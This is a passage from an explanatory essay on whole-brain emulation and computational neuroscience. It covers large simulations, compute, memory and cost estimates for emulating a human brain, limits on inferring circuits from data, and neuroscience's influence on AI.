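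Blue Brain published its best-known result in October 2015, a model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The modellers had measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of many types of neuron, but they didn't know which neurons were connected. So they used software to pack the cells into a virtual block, find where their branches came close together, and discard most of these contacts until the numbers matched laboratory measurements. The model reproduced several patterns of activity seen in real tissue, but it contained only about 0.015 percent of a rat's neurons and had no body, so it couldn't show behaviour. Schons mentions a later Blue Brain model with 4.2 million neurons, about 2 percent of a rat's brain.

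The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain at the end of 2024. They produced brain atlases, data and simulation software that other laboratories use, but no working model of a whole mouse or human brain. Markram's forecast was clearly wrong. Slow computers weren't the main reason, since a computer ran a network with as many neurons as a human brain only five years after his deadline, though its builders still had no human wiring map to put into it.

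### The largest simulations

The table compares Blue Brain's 2015 model with the two largest recent projects.

| | Rat cortex, Blue Brain (2015) | Human brain, Fudan University (2024) | Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 31,000 | 86 billion | nearly 10 million |
| Synapses | 37 million | 47.8 trillion | 26 billion |
| Synapses per neuron | about 1,200 | about 560 | about 2,600 |
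| Neuron model | many compartments | simple and identical | many compartments |
| Source of wiring | inferred from the shapes of cells | inferred from MRI scans | statistics from many animals |

Jianfeng Feng, a mathematician at Fudan University in Shanghai, led the human-scale simulation and used scans of his own brain to guide its wiring. His team ran it on 14,012 GPUs, chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Schons reports that the computer took about 10 hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. At that speed, simulating eight hours of activity would take about 40 days.

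Much of the engineering went into moving data between the chips. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, explain that neurons are fairly easy to divide among many processors and update separately, but their spikes then have to reach synapses on other processors. If any of 14,000 GPUs could send data directly to any other, there would be 98 million routes. Feng's team instead put the GPUs into groups, allowed direct connections within each group, and gave each group a "bridge" to forward data to the others. With 100 groups of 140, for example, this would leave about a million routes. The team also had the GPUs calculate while sending and receiving data, so they spent less time waiting.

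Wang and Aimone estimate that the simulation had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the speed of an exascale computer, which can perform 10¹⁸ operations per second. They infer that today's largest computers are almost big enough to model every synapse. However, the simulation still ran 120 times slower than a brain. The estimate of a tenth of the synapses is very rough. The simulation had 28 percent of the synapses if a human brain has 170 trillion, but only 5 percent if it has a quadrillion (10¹⁵), which is Wang and Aimone's own figure.

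The mouse cortex simulation had about 8,600 times fewer neurons, yet it ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that was the fastest in the world in 2020. The simulation used compartment models of neurons, which take so much computing that less is left for adding neurons.

### Why neuron count isn't fidelity

In 2021 Japanese researchers simulated the 68 billion neurons of the human cerebellum, according to Schons. Those are 79 percent of the neurons in a human brain, but they account for only a small part of its abilities. The cerebellum mainly helps to coordinate movement and has none of the cortex's circuits for language or planning. A few people are born with almost no cerebellum, and some of them can walk and talk, although they learn late.

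In 2009 IBM researchers announced a simulation with a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, comparable in size to a cat's cortex. Markram publicly objected that the network was nothing like a cat's brain because its neurons were points without branches or realistic ion channels. He was right that size alone proved little, though his own simulations of detailed neurons also relied on inferred wiring.

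The Fudan simulation's wiring is its greatest weakness. An MRI scan can estimate how strongly two regions are connected, but it can't show which neuron connects to which. A cubic millimetre of human brain contains roughly 70,000 neurons, so two regions of that size have about 4.9 billion possible pairs between them, and the scan gives only a rough overall figure for all of them. A simulation can match that figure while getting nearly every connection wrong.

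Feng's team converted the simulated spikes into predicted signals from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The predictions correlated moderately with scans of Feng at rest and during a visual task. However, Wang and Aimone write that the team had fitted the simulation to such scans, which makes the agreement less impressive than a prediction of new data would be. The signal also averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over more than a second, so many different networks could produce the same signal.

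A smaller model can therefore be better evidence about a brain than a larger one. Schons describes a 2020 model of about 52,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. Researchers adjusted the model's connections until its firing resembled recordings from living mice. The fly brain model is also far smaller than the Fudan simulation, but it uses real wiring, and many of its predictions held in living flies.

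### Counting the operations

The computing that an emulation needs depends on how detailed it has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would require between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second (FLOP/s), as Zanichelli and colleagues note. The lowest figure is for a network that doesn't model individual spikes. A spiking network would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a model with detailed electrical activity in each neuron about 10²², and a model that tracks the distribution of protein complexes about 10³⁰. The storage estimates ranged from 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 10²⁸ bits.

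Zanichelli and colleagues narrow this down by considering two kinds of model. The first uses leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons, which each take 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, and synapses whose response rises and fades. The second uses neurons with five compartments and Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels, and synapses that weaken and recover over a few seconds of use. One Hodgkin–Huxley compartment takes between a few hundred and well over a thousand operations per millisecond. The data repository for their estimates uses 3,450 operations per millisecond for the five-compartment neuron, or 690 per compartment.

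The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so it updates everything 10,000 times per second. Each of the more complicated synapses takes about eight operations per step. The following table assumes four operations per step for each simpler synapse, 86 billion neurons, and 170 trillion synapses.

| | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per neuron per second | 40,000 | 3.45 million |
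| All neurons | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Operations per synapse per second | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| All synapses | 6.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total (FLOP/s) | 6.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Each neuron in the second model requires 86 times as much computation, but the total only doubles because there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron. Synapses account for 98 percent of the computation in the five-compartment model. El Capitan, a US supercomputer that performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, could run that model at one-eighth of real time if it did only arithmetic, with perfect efficiency.

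Published summaries of the 2025 estimates disagree. The report's website gives about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a human brain, which is close to the totals above. Schons's lay guide gives 1 to 10 million operations per second for a neuron and its synapses, which implies at most 9 × 10¹⁷ for the whole brain. The guide's figure can't be for the detailed model, because 2,000 synapses at 80,000 operations each already take 160 million.

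These totals also leave out neuromodulation and glia, and neither model can form lasting memories. Zanichelli and colleagues add that a highly detailed neuron might need hundreds of compartments. With 500, the neurons alone would take 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, twice as many as the entire five-compartment model. Wang and Aimone likewise suspect that modeling branches and learning could eventually make neurons require more computation than synapses.

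### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

A computer has to store the state of every synapse and fetch it whenever it changes. At 32-bit precision, each number takes four bytes. A synapse that weakens and recovers needs three such numbers, plus one to identify the receiving neuron, or 16 bytes in total. For 170 trillion synapses, that is 2.7 petabytes, or 2.7 million gigabytes. The neurons need only a few thousandths as much memory.

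The next table shows how many Nvidia H100s, a GPU widely used for AI, would be enough for each part of the job. It assumes that every synapse is updated at every step.

| | One H100 | Whole brain | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the synapses | 80 gigabytes | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| Doing the arithmetic | 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second | about 210,000 |
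| Reading the synapses from memory | 3 terabytes per second | 27 million terabytes per second | about 9 million |

Reading the data takes far longer than using it. An H100 could perform about 360 operations in the time it takes to fetch 16 bytes, but the synapse requires only eight. The chip's arithmetic circuits would therefore be idle about 98 percent of the time.

This is why comparisons with the advertised speed of AI computers can mislead. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a human brain emulation could run on xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 H100s have a theoretical speed of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The H100 reaches its theoretical speed with special circuits for multiplying large, dense grids of numbers. Brain connections are sparse and irregular, so a brain simulation could make little use of those circuits. If the simulation had to read every synapse from memory at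 every step, memory speed would limit Colossus to about one-ninetieth of real time.

Waiting for faster chips helps less than one might expect, because memory and the connections between chips have improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and connection speed 1.4-fold. Over ten years, these rates make arithmetic 243 times faster, memory about 10 times faster, and connections about 5 times faster. Memory capacity has also lagged. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the arithmetic speed of Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004, but only 540 times its memory.

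### Updating synapses only when they are used

A program can avoid most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many neurons fire only about once per second, so a synapse updated 10,000 times per second does almost nothing at nearly every step.

Suppose a synapse has used up half its resources and recovers towards a full stock with a time constant of 0.8 seconds. If the next spike arrives one second later, the program can calculate the new stock directly:

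1 − 0.5 × e^(−1/0.8) = 0.86

This replaces 10,000 small updates. Calculating the synapse's full response takes about 100 operations per spike. If neurons fire once per second on average, simulating all the synapses takes 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 800 times fewer than before.

The saving for the whole model is much smaller. The voltage in a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron changes continuously, so the program still has to update the neurons at every step, which takes 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. This limits the reduction in the total to about 46-fold. For a human brain, the operation counts above don't support Zanichelli and colleagues' statement that even this model would need several orders of magnitude less computing. Point neurons would save much more, since both parts of the calculation would be small.

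The method also works less well when many neurons fire at once, because the program must track all the spikes and fetch synapses from scattered places in memory. Some researchers use neuromorphic chips, which are designed to calculate mainly when spikes arrive. Sandia National Laboratories fitted the entire FlyWire connectome onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips and ran it more than 100 times faster than on conventional hardware. The speedup was greatest when few neurons were active.

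Extending this to a human brain would take an enormous amount of hardware. Hala Point, a large machine built from Loihi 2 chips, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Seventy-five such machines could hold enough neurons for a human brain, but holding 170 trillion synapses would take about 1,300.

### What would an emulation cost to run?

A human brain emulation running in real time would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s or equivalent chips, according to one 2026 estimate. The estimate assumes that each neuron is modeled as five compartments and that synapses are updated only when spikes arrive. It also includes long-term learning, which roughly doubles the memory needed for each synapse, and assumes that many of the numbers are stored at 16-bit precision, which saves some memory.

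The high estimate of about 44,000 chips comes from dividing 3.5 petabytes of memory by 80 gigabytes per chip. The central estimate of 20,000 assumes that modellers can delete enough weak synapses to reduce the memory to about 2 petabytes, and the low estimate of 10,000 assumes they can reduce it to about 1 petabyte. Nobody has shown that a biological brain model would still behave correctly after losing so many synapses. Deleting them could be especially harmful in a model that learns, because a weak synapse may become strong later.

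The number of synapses is another large uncertainty. If a human brain has a quadrillion of them, the high estimate rises from 40,000 chips to about 235,000. More detailed neuron models, with 500 compartments per neuron, would also raise it. Arithmetic would again become the limit, and the emulation would need about 230,000 chips even at 16-bit precision.

The estimate looks optimistic given the Fudan simulation, which used 14,012 GPUs to run simpler neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses 120 times slower than real time. If the number of GPUs had to grow in proportion to both speed and synapses, running 170 trillion synapses in real time would take 14,012 × 120 × 3.6, or about six million, GPUs of the same kind. Newer chips and better software should reduce this number greatly, but nobody has yet demonstrated the 300-fold improvement needed to reach 20,000.

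Renting an H100 costs about $2 per hour, so 20,000 would cost $40,000 per hour, or $350 million for a year of continuous operation. The hourly cost is 200 times that of a skilled worker paid $200 per hour. This excludes the cost of building the model. Zanichelli and colleagues don't estimate the computing needed to fit the model's parameters, because it varies too much between methods. If fitting required a million seconds of simulated activity, for example, it would add about $11 million at the same rental price.

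Human-scale emulations probably couldn't run much faster than a human brain. The calculations for the neurons take about 11 microseconds per step when divided among 20,000 chips. Each step represents 100 microseconds of brain time, so the chips could run at up to nine times real speed if communication took no time. Allowing for communication, the 2026 estimate puts the limit at about five times. More chips would shorten the calculations, but they would also have to exchange data. At 100 times real speed, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, and a message between computers in a cluster takes at least that long.

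Open-ended learning would be expensive at these speeds. If a generic emulation needed an upbringing before it could do a job, 18 simulated years at real speed would cost about $6.3 billion. At five times real speed on the same chips, the upbringing would take 3.6 years and cost about $1.3 billion. The owner could then copy the trained emulation without repeating the upbringing, but each running copy would need its own chips. Machines that match the brain's abilities without copying its workings might need far less computing, although Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that memory and bandwidth would constrain them too.

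## Can computing tools turn neural data into understanding?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, and written a simulator that calculates the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as an animal with three behaviours, which were running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had a complete map of the chip's wiring and a complete recording of its activity, a combination nobody has for any brain.

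Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether analysing the data would lead to a description like that.

They began with lesions, the equivalent of studying patients with brain damage. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped some games but not others. Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, and some games need a given job while starting up and others don't. It would therefore be a mistake to call a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor". The lesions didn't reveal what the transistors'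 jobs were.

Neuroscientists also study a neuron's tuning, meaning the features of the world that make it fire more. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and compared a transistor's spikes with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arose because the transistors' activity and the picture both changed between stages of the game.

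The connectivity analyses did somewhat better. One sorted the transistors by their connections and found several "types", some of which matched real functions, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Another used Granger causality, which infers that region X influences region Y if X's recorded past activity improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past provides. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly inferred communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

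The wiring map was still useful because it made the simulator possible. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, so with the map they could copy the chip without any of these analyses. This fits Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that copying a system requires knowing its local rules but little understanding of the whole, though modellers lack those rules for neurons.

### Is a chip a fair test?

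These methods could work better on brains than on chips, because brain regions are more specialised. A stroke can therefore take away a person's speech and leave their sight intact. The 6502 runs every game on the same general-purpose parts, with only the software changing, so no part of the chip specialises in Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but they argue that the chip ought to be easier to analyse, since it has one type of component, far fewer parts and no randomness, and experimenters can change anything in it.

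One can also object that Jonas and Kording used old methods on a badly designed experiment. They recorded the chip only while three games started up, and they acknowledge that lesions would have been more informative if it had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also applied the methods one after another, whereas a good laboratory would form a hypothesis from one result and design the next experiment to test it. Newer methods may do better, and Jonas and Kording proposed testing methods on the chip because its workings are already known. Their results are good evidence that more data won't automatically produce understanding, but only weak evidence that scientists can't understand the brain.

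### Different circuits, same activity

Part of the difficulty is that different circuits can produce the same recordings, as with the lobster's stomach rhythm. Suppose neurons A and B respond to light by firing at the same rate, and both connect to neuron C. In circuit 1, C's firing rate is A + B. In circuit 2, it is 3A − B, so B inhibits C instead of exciting it.

| Situation | A | B | C in circuit 1 | C in circuit 2 |
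|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dim light | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Bright light | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Bright light, B silenced | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

As long as A and B fire together, recordings can't distinguish the two circuits, because any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. Statisticians would say the weights aren't identifiable from these data. Silencing B distinguishes the circuits by showing the effect of A alone.

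A connectome would narrow the possibilities. If it showed no synapse from B to C, then B's weight would be 0 and A's would have to be 2. If it showed both synapses and B released an excitatory transmitter, that would rule out circuit 2. But weights of 0.5 and 1.5 would still fit just as well as weights of 1 and 1.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how much a connectome helps in predicting what neurons do. They simulated pairs of networks. In each pair, a "teacher" stood in for a real brain, and a "student" had the same wiring but unknown neuron and synapse properties. Training the student to do the teacher's task often left its neurons behaving differently from the teacher's, so the wiring and the task weren't enough to predict the activity. When they also trained the student to match recordings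 from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its other neurons came to match the teacher's too. Their theory can also identify which neurons are most worth recording.

The recordings help because the neurons influence one another. If the student has the wrong value for an unrecorded neuron, the mistake will often show up in a recorded one. This is encouraging for large brains, where researchers may be able to map far more neurons than they can record. But the teacher was a simple artificial network, whose neurons interacted only through the connections in the map. In the worm, neuropeptides also let neurons interact outside those connections.

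A model can predict well with the wrong wiring, and even the right weights may not give good predictions. *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction* (2024) considers chaotic networks, in which small errors grow over time. A modeller could recover the connections of such a network quite accurately and still be unable to forecast its activity for long.

### Predicting the mouse's visual cortex

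Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built one of the most accurate predictive models of brain activity so far, described in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. A foundation model is a network trained on a large, varied dataset so that it can be adapted to new uses with little extra data. The researchers recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice. They trained the shared part of the model on eight of the mice, using more than 900 minutes of recordings of about 66,000 neurons responding to natural videos.

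The model has four parts. One uses eye tracking to work out what the mouse could see, and another uses the mouse's running and pupil size to represent its state of attention. A shared core processes the video along with this information about attention. The last part converts the core's output into a prediction for each neuron. The model's internal units don't correspond to neurons in the mouse, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

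A neuron responds slightly differently each time the mouse watches the same video, so even a perfect model couldn't predict every response. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues divided the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by their estimate of the highest possible correlation. If the correlation is 0.52 and the estimated maximum is 0.8, the score is 0.65. Squaring the score gives roughly the share of the predictable variation that the model captures, here 42 percent. Their design scored 25 to 46 percent higher than the previous best model when they trained both on the same data.

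They then tested whether the core would work for new mice by freezing it and fitting only the other three parts to each of four mice. The median neuron in every mouse scored above 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of recording, whereas models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. The core also helped with kinds of image it had not been trained on, such as moving dots and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, the adapted models passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video, and the models trained from scratch again needed more than an hour.

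This saving was valuable for MICrONS, the project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The researchers could record each group of neurons for only 42 minutes on average before they had to preserve the tissue. The shared core raised the scores for these recordings from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. Researchers can show the model as many new videos as they like, which they can no longer do with the mouse. They could also use the model's representation of each neuron's responses to predict the neuron's anatomical type, the shape of its dendrites and some of its connections.

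### Forecasting a whole fish brain

The mouse model predicts how neurons respond to a video. ZAPBench, a public benchmark, poses the harder problem of forecasting a whole brain's activity from its recent past. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) based it on a two-hour calcium recording of 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish. The fish's head was fixed, but the fish could "swim" through a virtual environment by moving its tail. It experienced nine visual conditions, including flashes, moving dots and darkness.

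The microscope recorded each neuron every 0.914 seconds. A model receives either four readings (under four seconds) or 256 readings (about four minutes) and predicts the next 32 (about half a minute). Its score is the average difference between the predicted and recorded brightness of the neurons.

With four readings, the best method overall was a video network with 18 million adjustable weights, which forecasts the three-dimensional images directly. Its advantage was largest for the next reading. With 256 readings, four of the five methods did about equally well. One of the four, Time-Mix, predicts each neuron only from its own past. Brains work through neurons influencing one another, so a method that leaves out that influence can't explain much about a brain, however well it forecasts.

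The methods mostly beat simple rules of thumb, but sometimes only narrowly. One rule predicted each neuron's activity from its average response to the same moment in a repeating visual display. When models had four readings and forecast half a minute ahead, only 53 of 120 runs beat this rule. Lueckmann and colleagues also found that errors were often larger in the pallium, a region that probably helps with learning and memory. Nobody knows how much better a perfect model would do, since some of the brain's activity is random and some depends on unmeasured smells, sounds and chemical signals.

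### Does adding the wiring improve prediction?

Knowing the wiring should help because it reduces the number of weights a modeller has to find. Suppose each neuron's next reading is a weighted sum of the current readings of all 71,721 neurons. The modeller has to find 71,721 weights for each neuron, but the recording has only 7,879 time points, so infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. If a map showed that a neuron received synapses from only 500 others, the modeller would have only 500 weights to find for that neuron. The recording might be enough for that, although successive readings resemble one another and so carry less information than the same number of independent readings would.

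After the recording, Lueckmann and colleagues scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, so they can test this once proofreaders finish the map.

Results from smaller animals are mixed. In the worm, wiring predicted neurons' responses poorly, but in the fly's visual system, Lappalainen and colleagues needed the detailed wiring to make good predictions. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) suggests one reason for the difference, based on a simulation of the fly larva. The number and strength of each neuron's connections mostly determined the overall size of the simulated response, while the exact wiring affected where signals went and the patterns of activity in the mushroom body, a centre for learning. So whether wiring improves a prediction may depend on what is being predicted, and a benchmark that averages errors over the whole brain could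 hide the benefit.

### Prediction, control and explanation

Controlling neural activity can require a better model than predicting it. In the three-neuron example, both circuits predict C's response to any light, so either can be used to choose a light that makes C fire at a particular rate. But a doctor who wanted to change C's activity by acting on B would need to know which circuit is right, because silencing B has opposite effects in the two. An explanation would also have to cover what the circuit computes and how.

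Researchers have already used predictive models to control brain activity through the senses. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, they recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at 5,100 natural images, and trained a network to predict the responses. They then used the network to design new images and showed these to the mice while recording the same neurons. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain* (2025) describes the similar ambitions for people of Martin Schrimpf, who builds models that can influence high-level brain activity.

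The same mouse research illustrates how prediction can lead to theory. The team used a foundation model to measure how invariant each MICrONS neuron was, meaning how far an image could change without changing the neuron's response. They then compared these measurements with the wiring map and found that neurons tended to be more invariant than the neurons that sent them signals, and that less invariant neurons made more synapses. These are general patterns in how a circuit is organised, and the researchers would have struggled to find them without a model because they couldn't have shown the mouse enough images.

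Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, objects that scientists don't understand the AI models either. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," she says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). Takuya Ito of IBM Research views large AI models more favourably. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, he compares them to a new imaging technology, a tool that helps scientists form hypotheses they still have to test.

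The disagreement depends on whether a trained network is easier to understand than a brain. A network is certainly easier to experiment on, since researchers can read every weight, switch off any unit and repeat a test exactly. Mariya Toneva takes this approach in The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. She wanted to know why language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex when people listen to speech. She couldn't learn this from how well the models predicted brain activity, so her team developed a way to find and disturb particular representations inside a model.

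However, Jonas and Kording had the same complete access to their microprocessor, and the standard analyses still failed, so access is not enough without methods that can make sense of a network. Even a full explanation of the model might not apply to the brain, as Time-Mix shows. Researchers would have to check that the two work the same way, ideally by disturbing both and comparing the results.

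The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that neural foundation models partly generalise across species, brain regions and tasks, which suggests that neural activity follows rules a machine can learn. The rules may still be too complicated for people to grasp. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether predictive models will help explain the brain and whether an explanation must also include the body. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that the models will keep improving with more brain data.

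### Language models as research assistants

AI can also help neuroscientists without modelling a brain. An early test of this was BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published in 2024. Each question gave two versions of a neuroscience paper's abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered one. Language models picked the real result 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 63 percent for human experts and 50 percent for guessing. This showed that the models had learned many useful patterns from the literature. But choosing between two results is much easier than thinking of the experiment, and a discovery that contradicted the literature would be especially hard to recognise.

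Language models have improved greatly since then, and researchers now use them for everyday work. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), a simulation based on a fly's wiring, used three of Anthropic's Claude models to write some of the code, produce figures and edit the text. The researchers then reviewed the output. Together with software that traces neurons, such help reduces the labour each new dataset requires, and so loosens the complexity brake that Allen and Greaves described.

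Jonas and Kording were held back, though, because their analyses didn't produce the right concepts, not because the work took too much labour. They could get data easily, and the analyses ran quickly. One could test whether AI agents do better by giving them recordings from a chip and asking how it works. The chip would have to be unfamiliar, because descriptions of the 6502 are widely available online and the agents would probably recognise it.

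### Stanford's digital brain

On 2 November 2026, Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project, an ambitious attempt to predict human brain activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are funding the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

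Stanford's plan calls for far more data per person than Meta used for TRIBE v2, a model released earlier in the year that predicts functional MRI signals from video, sound and text. According to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, TRIBE v2's data cover 720 people and more than 1,000 hours, or about an hour and a half per person. Stanford's plan works out at 140 hours per person, which should make it much easier to model how individuals differ.

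Stanford will use a powerful MRI machine, which can locate brain activity to within about a millimetre but is slow, and a helmet of magnetic sensors, which can time activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. In the first of ten planned campaigns, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. They will use the two scanners in turn, so the model will have to combine activity from different sessions. The researchers also want the model to predict the effects of interventions. In *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026), Daniel Yamins, one of the project's scientists, says they hope to learn where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. Recordings of people watching videos may not be enough to show how to control a brain in this way.

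The boldest claim is the "super-resolution modeling hypothesis" in the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). The team proposes that a model that matches both kinds of scan and people's behaviour will represent brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can measure. They think the model could rival recordings from inside the skull.

This runs into the same identifiability problem as the Fudan simulation, because a scanner measures the combined effect of many thousands of neurons. If two neurons fire 20 times in total, the scan can't show whether each fired ten times or one fired all 20. Timing and behaviour rule out some possibilities, but they are unlikely to determine what each cell did. The hypothesis is more plausible for small groups of neurons that act together. Researchers could test it against electrode recordings from patients undergoing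 brain surgery, as long as the model wasn't trained on those recordings.

The Transmitter reported that questions remained about whether the project was feasible and scientifically useful. On 11 November the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit its volunteers.

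## Has AI progress depended on knowledge of the brain?

AI researchers have borrowed several important ideas from the study of brains and animals, but only in outline, and often decades before the ideas proved useful. Today's language models draw more on mathematics, computing power and huge amounts of human writing than on brain science. Their success is evidence against Allen and Greaves's view that engineers would first need a scientific understanding of human cognition. Brain science might still help with abilities that AI lacks, such as learning from little experience.

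### What AI took from neuroscience

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a neuron as a unit that fires when enough of its inputs are active. A unit with two inputs computes "and" if it fires only when both are active, and "or" if it fires when at least one is. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt added a way for such units to learn by correcting their errors. The units left out the dendrites, ion channels and chemistry of real neurons. Artificial networks still use units of roughly this kind, though most now give a graded output instead of an all-or-nothing one.

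*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) traces convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, back to recordings from the visual cortex of cats. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found "simple" cells that respond to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and "complex" cells that respond to the same edge anywhere in a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modelled on these two kinds of cell. One layer detects a small pattern anywhere in the image, and the next registers whether the pattern appeared nearby, so the network can still recognise a shape that has moved. Yann LeCun and others trained a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and a much larger one won the leading image-recognition contest in 2012.

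Even with convolutional networks, engineers departed from the biology. These networks use the same weights at every position in an image, so a filter three pixels wide and three high needs only nine weights, however large the image. A brain can't share weights this way, because each patch of visual cortex has its own synapses.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, ideas have travelled in both directions. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on experiments in which animals learn to value a signal that predicts another signal. Their method, temporal-difference learning, corrects each prediction by the error

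δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the future reward the learner expects, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose an animal has learned that a light means food, so V(light) = 1, and a bell now comes before the light. The bell starts with a value of 0. If γ is 1, the error when the light comes on is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the bell gains value before any food arrives.

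In the 1990s neuroscientists found that some dopamine neurons fire in a pattern much like this error. They respond to an unexpected reward, stop responding to the reward once a cue predicts it, and pause if the predicted reward doesn't come. The algorithm became a theory of dopamine, although researchers had developed it from the study of animal behaviour without needing a map of the dopamine system.

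DeepMind, an AI company co-founded by the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis, borrowed another idea for the Atari-playing program it announced in 2013. Successive moments of a game are very similar, and a network that trains on them in order tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. DeepMind's program stored its experiences and trained on them again in random order. The hippocampus also replays recent experiences during rest and sleep, which may help the cortex learn them gradually. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes this program as perhaps the peak of optimism about brain-inspired AI.

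All these ideas concern what a neural system computes, and none required a detailed account of how cells carry out the computation. Hassabis and colleagues defend this focus on the brain's goals and algorithms. They consider its physical mechanisms less relevant, and distinguish their work from the Blue Brain Project on that basis.

### What owes little to the brain

Engineers train almost all modern networks by backpropagation. The program compares the network's output with the right answer, uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were among the first to see what the method could do, but brains probably don't use it. Sending errors backwards through the network requires feedback connections with the same strengths as the forward ones, and separate phases for predicting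 and correcting. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 essay on LessWrong, points out that neither has an obvious counterpart in the brain.

It is less clear how much the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, drew on knowledge of the brain. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) describes transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention, as loosely inspired by attention in the brain. The Asterisk essay describes the transformer as owing little to the brain, and the way it works supports that view. For each word, a language model scores the earlier words for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from those words according to their weights. If two words score 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. A standard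 transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, whereas human vision saves effort by concentrating on a few places in turn.

The third ingredient is scale. Developers found that language models' errors fall predictably as they add parameters, text and computing power. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, accepted that new statistical methods and faster computers had contributed to AI's progress, and complained only that people overlooked neuroscience's contribution.

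### The bitter lesson

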